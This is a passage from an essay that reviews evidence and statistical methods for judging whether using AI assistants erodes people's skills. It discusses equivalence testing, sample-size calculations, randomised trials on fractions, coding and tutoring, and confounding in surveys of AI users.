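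The calculation assumes that everyone loses the same amount. If a fifth of people lose a full standard deviation and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is still 0.2 standard deviations, but the share below 70 rises to 5.0 per cent instead of 3.6. If only high scorers lose anything, the share hardly changes. Researchers therefore need to report how scores changed across the whole range. *Social Ecology of Children's Vulnerability to Environmental Pollutants* warns that when researchers can't identify the vulnerable people in advance, they may see a small change in the average and wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

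*What is an adverse effect?* (Bellinger, 2004) describes observers who dismiss small average deficits because they fall well short of the criteria for disease. Counting the people who fall below a cut-off can exaggerate a small effect. If the cut-off is 70, someone who drops from 71 to 69 is counted and someone who drops from 101 to 99 is not, although both have lost two points. It is also not obvious that a thousand engineers each taking slightly longer over a repair is as bad as one engineer no longer being able to do the job.

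The usual reply is that small losses across many people can add up to more than large losses among a few. For lead, *A Strategy for Comparing the Contributions of Environmental Chemicals* estimates that most of the total IQ loss occurred in children whose blood lead was below the official US level of concern at the time. A policy aimed only at the worst-affected children would have missed most of the harm.

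This reply is convincing when small losses lead to serious events. If thousands of doctors each become slightly more likely to miss a tumour, they will miss tumours in some additional patients, and the harm to those patients is serious. The reply is much weaker when the only result is that many people write slightly worse emails. A larger population also multiplies the burden of a precaution along with its benefit, so a large number of users does not by itself justify one.

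### Testing whether a loss is small enough

Once the firm has chosen its threshold, it can check whether a study rules out a loss that large. An *equivalence test* does this by setting a margin on either side of zero and testing whether the difference lies inside it. Lakens describes a common version that amounts to checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. This interval is a range of effects calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 90 per cent of repeated studies.

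Because the firm worries only about a loss, it needs to check only one end of the interval. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, calls this a test for non-inferiority and says that researchers should specify the range in advance. Researchers have also tested for equivalence in studies of cognitive harm, including a trial of general anaesthesia in infants.

Here are three possible studies of the ten-fault test, with the firm's threshold of 0.4 faults. A negative loss means the AI users did better.

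| Engineers per group | Average loss (faults) | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.8 | 0.57 to 1.03 | Harm shown, and large enough to matter |
| 400 | 0.1 | −0.13 to 0.33 | A loss of 0.4 or more excluded |
| 50 | 0.1 | −0.56 to 0.76 | Undecided |

Two of the studies found the same average loss of 0.1, and neither result is statistically significant. The study with 400 engineers per group is good evidence that there is no loss large enough to matter to the firm. In the study with 50 per group, the true loss could be nearly twice the threshold, or the assistant could have improved the engineers' debugging.

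A loss can also be real but too small to matter. With 5,000 engineers per group and an average loss of 0.15 faults, the interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.22. The result would be statistically significant, but the firm should not pay for the practice sessions.

The fraction experiment falls between these cases. If scores varied about equally in both groups, the interval for the loss runs from roughly d = 0.03 to 0.30. Someone who had set a threshold of 0.2 could conclude that AI use lowered performance on that test, but could not tell whether the loss was large enough to matter.

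### How many people it takes

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 comes from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The formula gives about 393 people per group for d = 0.2 and about 1,570 for d = 0.1. Detecting a loss equivalent to one IQ point would take about 3,500 per group.

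Ruling out a loss takes similar numbers of people. Lakens calculates that an equivalence test needs 429 people per group for a margin of 0.2 and 1,713 for a margin of 0.1. If only a loss matters, about 310 per group are enough for a margin of 0.2. These figures all assume the true effect is zero. If AI use causes a loss of 0.1, showing that the loss is smaller than 0.2 takes about 1,240 people per group.

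Dropout raises the required sample size further. If a fifth of participants leave, researchers have to recruit about 490 people per group to finish with 393, or about 1,960 to finish with 1,570.

Trials that assign whole classes or teams need still more people, because pupils who share a teacher tend to have similar scores. If each class has 25 pupils and a tenth of the variation in scores is between classes, the trial needs 3.4 times as many pupils, or about 1,340 per group instead of 393.

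*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students practised with a chatbot and then took an exam without it. The chatbot group scored 0.054 lower on a normalised scale, with a standard error of 0.022, which would ordinarily be statistically significant. After a correction for the small number of clusters, the difference was no longer significant.

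Testing people at the start can reduce the number of participants a study needs. If first and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score roughly halves the required sample, to about 200 per group for an effect of d = 0.2. This is another reason for the hospital group to test its dosimetrists before the software arrives.

Most existing studies are far smaller. With 55 people per group, about the size of the median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, the interval would exclude only losses larger than about d = 0.32, even if both groups had the same average. If the true loss were d = 0.2, a study of this size would show no significant difference about 82% of the time.

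If the groups in a study of this size score about the same, AI users have almost certainly not lost a full standard deviation of skill on average over the period studied. But they could have lost 0.2 standard deviations on average, and a minority could have lost much more. A six-week study also can't rule out a large loss after two years, however many people took part.

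## What short trials show, and how far they extend

Researchers have now run many randomised trials in which some people work with AI for a while and everyone then takes a test without it. Most last an hour or less. The AI users did worse on the test than people who never had AI in some trials, about as well in others, and better in several. None of these trials directly measures what an engineer loses in two years. But the reasons their results differ help show which uses of AI reduce people's practice, and how much weight to give a result from one session.

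### Ten minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports the largest set of experiments to find a loss. Grace Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online, and 354 of them worked through 15 fraction problems in the first of three experiments. The researchers gave 191 of these participants, chosen at random, an AI assistant for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their score.

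People who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, while those who never had it solved 73 per cent (d = 0.42). The people who had used it also skipped more problems, 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

Much of this gap may come from how the researchers chose whose results to count. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, reasoning that people who scored that low could not do basic fractions. But someone with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. The rules removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The researchers therefore compared nearly everyone who had AI with the better three-quarters of those who did not.

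Including the excluded people could shrink the gap, depending on the scores we assume for them. If none of them would have solved any test problems, both groups average 55 per cent and the gap disappears. If they would have solved one problem in five, the gap is about 4 points instead of 16.

Randomly assigned groups stay comparable only if the researchers keep everyone in the analysis, or exclude people based on something AI could not have affected, such as a score from before anyone used it.

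Grace Liu and colleagues pointed out this flaw and corrected it in their second experiment, the 585-person trial described in the previous section. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. This removed 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the group without AI. The group without AI also had a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared before the test, so that both groups lost something from their screens.

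The gap shrank to six points (71 per cent against 77; d = 0.19, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). The difference in skipped problems, 10 per cent against 7, could easily be chance. A gap of about four points remains when the excluded people are counted with scores of zero, so this result is much more robust than the first. The new sidebar and new participants may also have helped narrow the gap, so we can't attribute all of the change to the exclusions.

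The third experiment tested reading. Participants answered five questions about pairs of short texts, with or without an AI assistant, and then three more without it. The AI group got 76 per cent of the last three right, and the other group got 89 per cent (d = 0.42). The AI group skipped 8 per cent and the other group 1 per cent, with any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. Only 168 people remained after exclusions, and the interval for d runs from 0.11 to 0.73. The researchers based exclusions on a question everyone answered before the AI appeared, and the gap remained when they removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups more equal in size.

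The second and third experiments are good evidence that ten minutes of AI help can lower scores immediately afterwards. They are weaker evidence of lost skill, because ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen similar problems, and most of the AI group had not. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem that people without AI had recently attempted by hand.

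Motivation probably played a part too. In each of the three experiments, the difference in skipped problems is about half as large as the difference in problems solved. Some people who skipped would have got the answer wrong anyway, but others may have lost patience. A bonus for each correct answer would have helped to distinguish these groups.

### People who choose how to use AI

After the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27 per cent had asked for hints or clarification, and 12 per cent had not used the assistant. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the test problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints or clarification, which was about the same as the group without AI.

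Participants chose how to use the assistant rather than being randomly assigned, so this comparison can't establish that asking for hints is harmless and asking for answers is harmful. Those who ignored the assistant solved 89 per cent of the test problems, while the group without AI solved 77 per cent. Both worked unaided throughout, so AI use can't explain the difference. Those who ignored the assistant were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the three easy problems at the start were too crude a test to reveal it.

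*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a randomised test of how people use AI. Its participants also practised fractions, and after each problem a random half of those with an assistant saw a short message about how much of the work they had left to it and what that meant for their practice. They asked for fewer complete answers than the other half, and their odds of solving a problem in the later test without AI were about 1.5 times as high. The 95 per cent interval, 0.98 to 2.33, only just includes no effect. The message may also have helped in some way other than changing how people used the assistant, for instance by making them think harder about fractions.

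The same researchers offered some participants more points for solving problems with less help. These participants used the assistant less often but did no better on the test. Using AI less may therefore do little good if people still give it the part they need to practise.

### Whether the AI replaces the practice

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a task much closer to the engineer's job. They asked 52 mostly junior software developers to write two features using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. One group had an AI assistant that could produce correct code at any time, and the other coded by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, a difference of d = 0.74. With so few people, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be modest or very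 large.

This trial is better evidence about the engineer's new colleague than about her. None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose, but the AI users seem to have learned less of it. In its published account of the study, Anthropic reports that the largest difference was on debugging questions. Developers without AI ran into more errors, some involving concepts tested in the quiz, and had to fix them unaided. The AI users finished only about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

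*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cited earlier for its survey of other trials, also reports an experiment of its own, which had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. One group could use any AI tool, and the other could use only ordinary resources such as the web. Both groups then took a knowledge test without AI, and the AI group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. A week later, it led by the same margin on a longer test with new questions, and the essays it wrote without AI were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

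In the coding trial, the AI could do what the quiz later tested, whereas in the essay trial it could write sentences but the test was on gene editing. Students who had less to write also had more time to read. Those with AI access spent 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more time reading and searching. Most of those who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things.

Two features of the essay trial probably made AI look better than it would in ordinary life. Students had little else to do during the session, so both groups spent about the same total time learning. An engineer who finishes a repair early with AI will usually start another task instead of studying it. Students with AI access also broke the rules more often on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating could account for up to about a third of the immediate gain.

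Maier and colleagues' fraction trial falls between the two. It compared 146 people who had no AI with 137 who had the assistant without the messages or points that other groups received. The AI users solved 62 per cent of the test problems and those without AI solved 65 per cent. This is no evidence of harm, but the interval for the difference, converted to d, runs from a loss of about 0.3 to a gain of about 0.1, so the result is compatible with the loss of 0.19 that Grace Liu and colleagues found.

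If the results of the two fraction trials do differ, the interface is a likely reason. Maier and colleagues designed an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only when someone explicitly asked for one. Fewer than 40 per cent of the people who had only the assistant ever asked. The researchers also told participants that a test without AI would follow, which gave them a reason to keep practising.

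However, making people work alone first is not always better. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it from the start did better than those who first had to read on their own.

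### Accuracy, speed and the comparison group

Whether a trial finds harm can also depend on which outcome it measures. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people arranged objects according to logical clues before, during and after a 20-minute phase in which two of three groups could buy help. Each request revealed where one object belonged and cost a fraction of a point, and points were worth money.

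In the final phase, when nobody had help, all three groups were equally accurate. But people who had been able to buy help at the lowest price took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had never had any. Taking about a fifth longer hardly matters if the engineer has all day to find a fault, but it is expensive if customers can't pay until she finds it.

The researchers excluded 26 of their original 150 participants, eight of them because their reported AI use did not match the logs. That mismatch arose after participants were assigned to groups, so excluding people for it could affect the groups differently. However, too few people were excluded here to have the effect that exclusions had in the first fraction experiment.

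An earlier version of the puzzle experiment, *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), gave a less clear result. Some of the 132 participants could ask an AI to reveal three positions in a puzzle per request, and others only one. Later, without AI, those who had received more help per request did about as well as those who had received none. Those who had received less help per request did slightly worse, though this could be chance. If AI weakened skills only by replacing practice, we would expect the people who received more help per request to do worse than those who received less. Heavy users did worse than non-users with similar starting scores, but they too had chosen how much help to request.

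Finally, "without AI" means different things in different trials. In the fraction experiments, the comparison group practised exactly the skill on the test and saw the correct solution after every mistake. That is close to ideal practice, so almost anything that replaces it will look harmful. Contractor and Reyes's comparison group had to find information on the web, which an AI can do faster. An engineer who stops using an assistant would be somewhere in between, because she would get more practice but nobody would show her the right answer after each failed repair.

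In the table, a minus sign means that people who had used AI did worse on the test without it.

| Trial | Work done with AI | Test without AI | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace Liu and colleagues, first | 12 fraction problems | Immediately | −0.42, probably too large because of exclusions |
| Same paper, second | 11 fraction problems | Immediately | −0.19 |
| Same paper, third | 5 reading questions | Immediately | −0.42 |
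| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes of coding with a new library | Minutes later | −0.74 |
| Maier and colleagues | 10 fraction problems | Immediately | −0.09, compatible with no effect |
| Wu, Belem and colleagues | 20 minutes of logic puzzles | Soon afterwards | None in accuracy, but slower with cheap AI |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes of study and writing | Immediately and a week later | +0.27 both times |

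Contractor and Reyes also pooled 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, which is evidence against the view that AI damages learning in general. But the average is a poor forecast for the engineer, because it includes tools built to teach, and hers simply does the work.

### Trials lasting weeks or a semester

Nearly all longer trials take place in schools and universities. The best-known result comes from Bastani and colleagues (2025), who had Turkish high-school students practise maths with a chatbot based on GPT-4. These students solved more practice problems than students without the chatbot, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam taken without AI. This loss is not statistically significant once corrected for clustering. Another group, whose chatbot gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions, did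 not show the same loss. Students with the unrestricted chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, which is a reason to distrust the engineer's own view of her skills.

More encouragingly, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led the use of the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. Stronger pupils gained most. If pupils took the test without the tutor, as is normal for a school test, the gain reflects real learning. But a teacher was there to keep them working, and an engineer using an assistant alone has no such supervision.

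A University of Maryland trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors found lower grades instead (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Among sections of the same course, those with access to an AI tutor had grades 0.37 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, but the evidence for it was weaker. Students with the tutor were also 0.90 standard deviations less active in the university's online learning system.

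Final grades are a weak measure of unassisted performance. They usually combine exams with homework and sometimes participation, so a student who does less coursework can get a lower grade without knowing less. Students could also use AI for homework whether or not their section had the tutor. The result is a reason for caution about adding a tutor to a course, but it doesn't show how much worse students performed without AI. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that another AI tutoring study by the same researcher found some signs of benefits for struggling middle-school pupils.

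The largest of these trials, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), measured the right outcome, which is how well students perform without AI. It enrolled 7,200 students in 55 classes and let instructors design their own AI tools, such as coaches that question students or simulated clients for them to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. They compared exam results with those from earlier years, using exams taken without AI, typically on paper under supervision. The tools raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations in an analysis of class averages and by 0.32 in an analysis of individual students. The intervals around these estimates are wide, from almost zero to more than half a standard deviation.

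This trial has its own problem with exclusions, because the researchers left out classes whose instructor, curriculum or assessments changed meaningfully during the study. An instructor who has just built AI into a course may be more likely to rewrite its curriculum or exams, so the rule could remove more classes from one group than from the other. Registering the rule in advance kept the researchers from choosing it to suit the results, but it does not make the remaining classes comparable.

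Unequal dropout can cause the same problem. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of an AI tutoring platform for science pupils in England, 33.2 per cent of the comparison group missed the final test, against 27.7 per cent of the AI group. The AI group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher. The true benefit is larger than this if the pupils missing from the comparison group were mostly weak, and smaller if they were mostly strong.

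Li and colleagues attribute their better results to letting instructors design the tools. That may be right, but no one randomly assigned classes to instructors' tools or a standard chatbot, and the trial had too few classes to show which tools worked. Although the trial ran for three semesters, a student typically used the tools in one course for one term. Even the longest of these trials therefore falls far short of two years of daily use, and none of them tested experienced adults, who might lose skills they already have.

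### From one session to a year

Multiplying the effect of a short trial to estimate long-term loss gives absurd results. If the engineer lost 0.2 standard deviations in a session every working day, she would be 50 standard deviations worse after a year. Most of the loss measured in the fraction experiments must therefore be temporary.

Suppose instead that her score is 0.2 lower immediately after a session but recovers nearly all of that overnight, and that a full week of sessions leaves a lasting loss of only 0.01. That small loss could develop in at least three ways.

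The losses could *accumulate*, with each week adding another 0.01 and the user recovering nothing. Grace Liu and colleagues suggest this might happen because someone used to instant answers starts to expect tasks to take seconds, so unaided work feels harder and she hands over more of it.

The losses could *level off*. The engineer still reads code and repairs the occasional fault by hand, which might restore a tenth of her total loss each week. The loss would then stop growing at 0.10, because she would regain 0.01 each week, the same amount she loses.

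The losses could also *disappear with practice*. Suppose they follow the levelling-off pattern for the first three months. Then the programmer learns to ask for explanations instead of finished repairs, or her employer sets aside time for debugging by hand. New losses stop, and she keeps recovering a tenth of the remaining loss each week.

| Weeks of AI use | Accumulates | Levels off | Disappears with practice |
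|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 26 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 52 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

In this invented example, a test immediately after one session would find a loss of 0.2 in all three cases, so it could not distinguish them. The lasting loss reaches 0.2 only in the accumulating case, after 20 weeks. At that threshold, the firm in the previous section would pay for practice sessions.

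The engineer's new colleague never formed the skill, so he would close his gap only by doing the practice he missed. He becomes less likely to do it once his employer assumes he already has the skill.

The trials so far give almost no evidence about which pattern is most likely. None of the single-session experiments that found a loss tested people again the next day. Contractor and Reyes did test again after a week, but they found a lasting gain. The evidence is too weak for a firm conclusion about the engineer. The short trials make a loss plausible if her assistant does nearly all the debugging, but they give no usable estimate of its size.

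Repeated tests could distinguish the three patterns. To separate the temporary part of the loss from the rest, researchers would test people immediately after a session with AI and again the next morning, before they use it. They would also test both groups, working without AI, at the start and after three, six and twelve months, with new problems of similar difficulty each time. At least three later tests would be needed, because a loss that grows and then levels off can look like steady growth in the first two.

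The later tests matter most because the losses in the table take time to diverge. At three months, the accumulating loss is only 0.06 larger than the other two, and a trial would need more than 4,000 people per group to detect that difference. At a year, it is 0.42 larger than the loss that levels off, and about 90 people per group would be enough. Another test after a month without AI, as suggested earlier for the dosimetrists, would show how much of the lost skill returns with practice.

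Frequent testing may preserve the skill being measured, because each test is also practice. An engineer who debugs by hand for two hours every quarter may keep a skill she would otherwise have lost. The researchers could check for this by randomly choosing some people in each group to skip the tests at three and six months. If AI users who skipped those tests do worse at twelve months than AI users who took them, and there is no such difference in the group without AI, the tests were protecting the skill.

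## Confounding in long-term comparisons of users and non-users

Trials of AI use rarely last longer than a semester, so anyone studying years of use has to compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not, or heavy users with light ones. Three surveys of this kind found that people who use or trust AI more report less careful thinking. None tested people's skills without AI, and all three could have found the same correlations even if AI had no effect on anyone.

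### What the surveys measured

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, recruited 666 people in the UK through social media. They rated on six-point scales how often they used AI tools, how much mental work they handed to devices and how critically they thought. Those who used AI more reported less critical thinking. The correlation, which can run from −1 to 1, is −0.49 in one of the paper's tables and −0.68 in another. Gerlich based the critical-thinking questions partly on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test in which people work through problems, but all eight in the printed questionnaire are self-ratings, such as how confident people are that they can recognise fake news.

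Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that the journal had printed twice. The corrected paper still gives identical figures for the effect of education on two outcomes, so its numbers need checking before anyone relies on their size.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59 per cent of them. The odds that they reported critical thinking roughly halved with each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale. People who were more confident in their own ability reported more critical thinking. Participants also said that most kinds of thinking took less effort with AI. Everyone in the survey used AI, so there were no non-users for comparison.

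Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.66 standard deviations less reflection, 0.41 less critical thinking and 0.21 less desire to understand why things work. The students rated themselves on all of these, including AI use, in a single questionnaire that took seven to ten minutes. The researchers often write of AI "effects", but they acknowledge that a survey at one point in time can show only associations.

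### Other ways to get the same correlation

People who dislike hard thinking may choose AI because it spares them the effort. This is *reverse causation*, in which the supposed outcome causes the exposure. Choudhuri and colleagues' statistical model assumes that AI use affects reflection, but data from a single survey cannot show that the effect runs in that direction. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants said they accepted the AI's output because they doubted their own ability, which suggests that the effect sometimes runs the other way.

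Workload could confound these comparisons, because a tight deadline can make someone use AI more and reflect less. In Lee and colleagues' study, 44 participants gave lack of time as a reason for not thinking critically, including a sales representative who used AI to meet a daily quota.

Age could also confound the comparison. Gerlich's youngest participants used AI most and rated their critical thinking lowest, but they had also had fewer years to learn to judge sources. The paper's main regression includes education as a predictor but not age. Education probably explains little by itself. Based on the correlations in Gerlich's table, adjusting for education would only move the correlation between AI use and critical thinking from −0.49 to about −0.42.

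People's decisions about whether to answer a survey can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose a firm has 200 engineers who use AI heavily and 200 who use it lightly, with 100 careful thinkers and 100 careless ones in each group, so AI use and careful thinking are unrelated. A survey about AI and thinking interests heavy users and careful thinkers, so 60 per cent of engineers with at least one of these traits answer it, compared with 10 per cent of those with neither. Among those who reply, 60 of the 120 heavy users are careful thinkers, compared with 60 of the 70 light users. Heavy users therefore appear to think less carefully, though in the firm as a whole they do not. Gerlich's participants volunteered through social media and Choudhuri and colleagues' through their instructors, so something like this could have happened in either survey.

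When people report both their AI use and their thinking, their opinions about AI can create a correlation between the two. A student who has read that chatbots make people lazy may remember using them often and also rate her own thinking poorly. Some of Gerlich's critical-thinking questions ask how people treat information from AI tools, so a person's attitude to AI affects the score directly. Choudhuri and colleagues checked for shared reporting bias and found that no single factor accounted for more than 27 per cent of the variation in answers. That check would detect a bias that dominated the questionnaire but could easily miss a moderate one.

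Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring AI use from computer logs and skill with a test. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested skill with short logic and reasoning problems but relied on self-reported use, and its sample was small because the researchers interviewed each participant individually. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found no study of general-purpose assistants, at any meaningful scale, that linked people's logged use to their own later performance without AI.

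### Deciding what to adjust for

Workload, age and reverse causation would remain problems even with better measurement. Researchers usually deal with a known confounder by *adjusting* for it. For workload, this means comparing users and non-users with the same workload, then averaging the results across workloads. Before choosing what to adjust for, researchers should draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

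For the engineer, the diagram would have arrows from workload to both AI use and debugging skill, because busy engineers use the assistant more and have less time to learn. Enjoyment of debugging would also have arrows to both. AI use would have an arrow to hours spent debugging by hand, which would have an arrow to skill. The researcher should adjust for workload and enjoyment of debugging because they affect both AI use and skill. This removes the confounding they cause if the researcher has measured them well, drawn the arrows in the right direction and included every other important common cause.

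AI use changes how many hours engineers spend debugging by hand, so adjusting for those hours can hide a loss of skill. Suppose an assistant cuts an engineer's practice from ten hours a month to two, and each lost hour lowers her test score by one point, for a total of eight. If the researcher compares only users and non-users who practise for the same number of hours, this difference disappears, because the lost practice is what lowered her score. The comparison could even favour AI, since someone who has an assistant and still practises for ten hours is probably unusually keen.

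In Gerlich's study, the estimated effect of AI use on critical thinking was −0.42 overall and −0.17 after adjusting for cognitive offloading. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of harm, for the reasons above. But if AI weakens thinking by encouraging people to offload it, a reader who treated −0.17 as the more careful estimate would miss more than half of the effect.

Confounding can affect comparisons even within a randomised trial. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, the gains persisted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. As in the fraction experiments, the students chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

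### Imitating the trial that nobody ran

A diagram helps researchers choose adjustments, but they can also choose the wrong people to compare. A firm might test engineers who have used the assistant for two years against engineers who have never used it. Neither group would include anyone who tried it and gave it up because their debugging was getting worse, so the remaining users would be the people it harmed least.

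To avoid this, researchers can write down the trial they would have run and then follow its rules with existing records. In the engineer's case, they would take everyone who had at least five years' experience and had not used an assistant before January 2025, and compare those who started that month with those who did not. They would count time from that month for both groups, keep people in their original group even if they later started or stopped using an assistant, and give everyone the ten-fault test two years later.

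This removes errors from selecting people based on what happened after they started. It does not address why some engineers started in January and others did not, so the researchers still have to assume that they have measured and adjusted for whatever made early users different.

### Testing people before they start

The most useful variable to adjust for is usually the skill itself, measured before anyone uses AI. In the earlier example of the firm, users averaged 64 on a debugging test and non-users 76, although the assistant had harmed nobody. If the two groups had also averaged 64 and 76 on a similar test two years earlier, there would be no sign of a loss.

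Adjusting for an earlier test score removes differences in starting skill and rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. The researcher still has to assume that people with the same first score would have progressed at the same rate without AI, and the first test has to be reliable. Suppose a 12-point gap between users and non-users comes entirely from starting skill. If half the variation in first scores within each group is random error, the adjustment removes only about half the gap, and the remaining six or so points look like harm from AI.

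*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses up to 30 months of school records on 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county, where about 80 per cent of pupils had started using AI by June 2025. AI users scored 5 to 6 per cent lower on entrance exams than non-users with similar earlier results. The two groups had done equally well in June 2022, before these tools were available. Pupils in the top third were slightly more likely to adopt AI than those in the bottom third, so the users were not mainly weak pupils.

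### Siblings, and the same person twice

Some confounders are hard to measure, such as how much a child's parents value learning. Comparing siblings removes whatever they share, including their parents, their home and part of their genes. Researchers have used this method to study paracetamol in pregnancy, and to study AI they could compare siblings whose schools had different rules on chatbots. The comparison assumes that siblings differ in AI use for reasons unrelated to their ability. If parents paid for a chatbot only for the child who was struggling, she would do worse than her brother regardless of the chatbot's effect. A sibling who copies the other's habits also reduces the difference between them.

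Comparing a person's earlier and later scores controls for her traits that stay constant, but ageing and practice at the test can still change her score, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy on new questions, measured just after they used AI, declined from week to week. The study had no group without AI, so the decline may have come from boredom. The before-and-after comparison of doctors performing colonoscopies has the same weakness.

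A study can also compare each person's results on two kinds of work over the same period. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) describes how Hausman and colleagues did this with about 36,000 students in Israel. After ChatGPT's release, students' grades rose by roughly 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses marked mostly on take-home work, relative to the same students' grades in other courses. Differences in ability between students can't explain this rise, but students could use AI for the take-home work, so the higher grades are weak evidence of what they could do alone.

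### Early and late adopters

When people start using AI at different times, researchers can compare the change in users' scores with the change in non-users' scores over the same months. If users fall from 70 to 66 while non-users rise from 72 to 73, the estimated effect is

(66 − 70) − (73 − 72) = −5.

The *difference-in-differences* method removes stable differences between users and non-users, as well as changes that affect both groups, such as a harder exam. Its main assumption is that without AI the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel.

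Strömberg and colleagues applied it to the monthly exams, which pupils took without AI. In the roughly six months after pupils started using AI, their exam scores fell by 20 per cent compared with those of pupils who never started. The AI users' homework scores rose by 18 per cent, and their time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45.

Several checks support a causal explanation. Users' and non-users' scores had moved together before the users started using AI. An illness or a family crisis might lead a pupil to use AI and also lower her marks, but only five pupils in the data had marks fall that much over six months without using AI. The result was similar on county-wide exams, which teachers could not adapt to their own classes.

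The weak point is the date each pupil started using AI, which pupils reported themselves in June 2025, after most of the exams. Teachers had told them to look up when they registered for their AI tools, but the researchers could not confirm that they did. A pupil whose marks fell sharply in the autumn might well wrongly recall taking up AI just before. If enough pupils did this, scores would be level before the reported date and fall after it, as they do in the data, even if AI had no effect.

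Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a related error in a study of scientists' productivity. That study dated each scientist's adoption of AI from the first paper that a detector flagged as AI-assisted. A month with many papers is more likely to include a flagged one, so recorded adoption dates tend to fall in productive months. Output then appears to rise at adoption even if AI has no effect.

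The size of the Chinese result is also a reason for caution. A fall of 20 per cent equals 1.4 standard deviations of pupils' average scores, or about half that within single subjects. Even the smaller figure is more than three times the loss of 0.19 that Bastani and colleagues found in their Turkish trial. Months of copied homework could plausibly do more damage than a few practice sessions, especially on exams covering recent lessons. The Chinese study is good evidence that pupils who hand their homework to AI learn less, but it would be a mistake to apply its numbers to the engineer, who learned to debug years before she had an assistant.

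About a fifth of the AI users spent as long on homework as non-users did, and they lost little. But AI use itself affects homework time, just as it affects the engineer's hours of practice. These pupils had similar earlier marks to the others, which makes the comparison fairer, though they may still have been more determined to learn. The result suggests, but doesn't establish, that pupils can use AI without much loss if they keep working.

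### An outcome that AI should not change

Researchers can test for hidden confounding by looking at an outcome that AI use should not affect. If AI users also do worse on that outcome, something other than AI is probably responsible.

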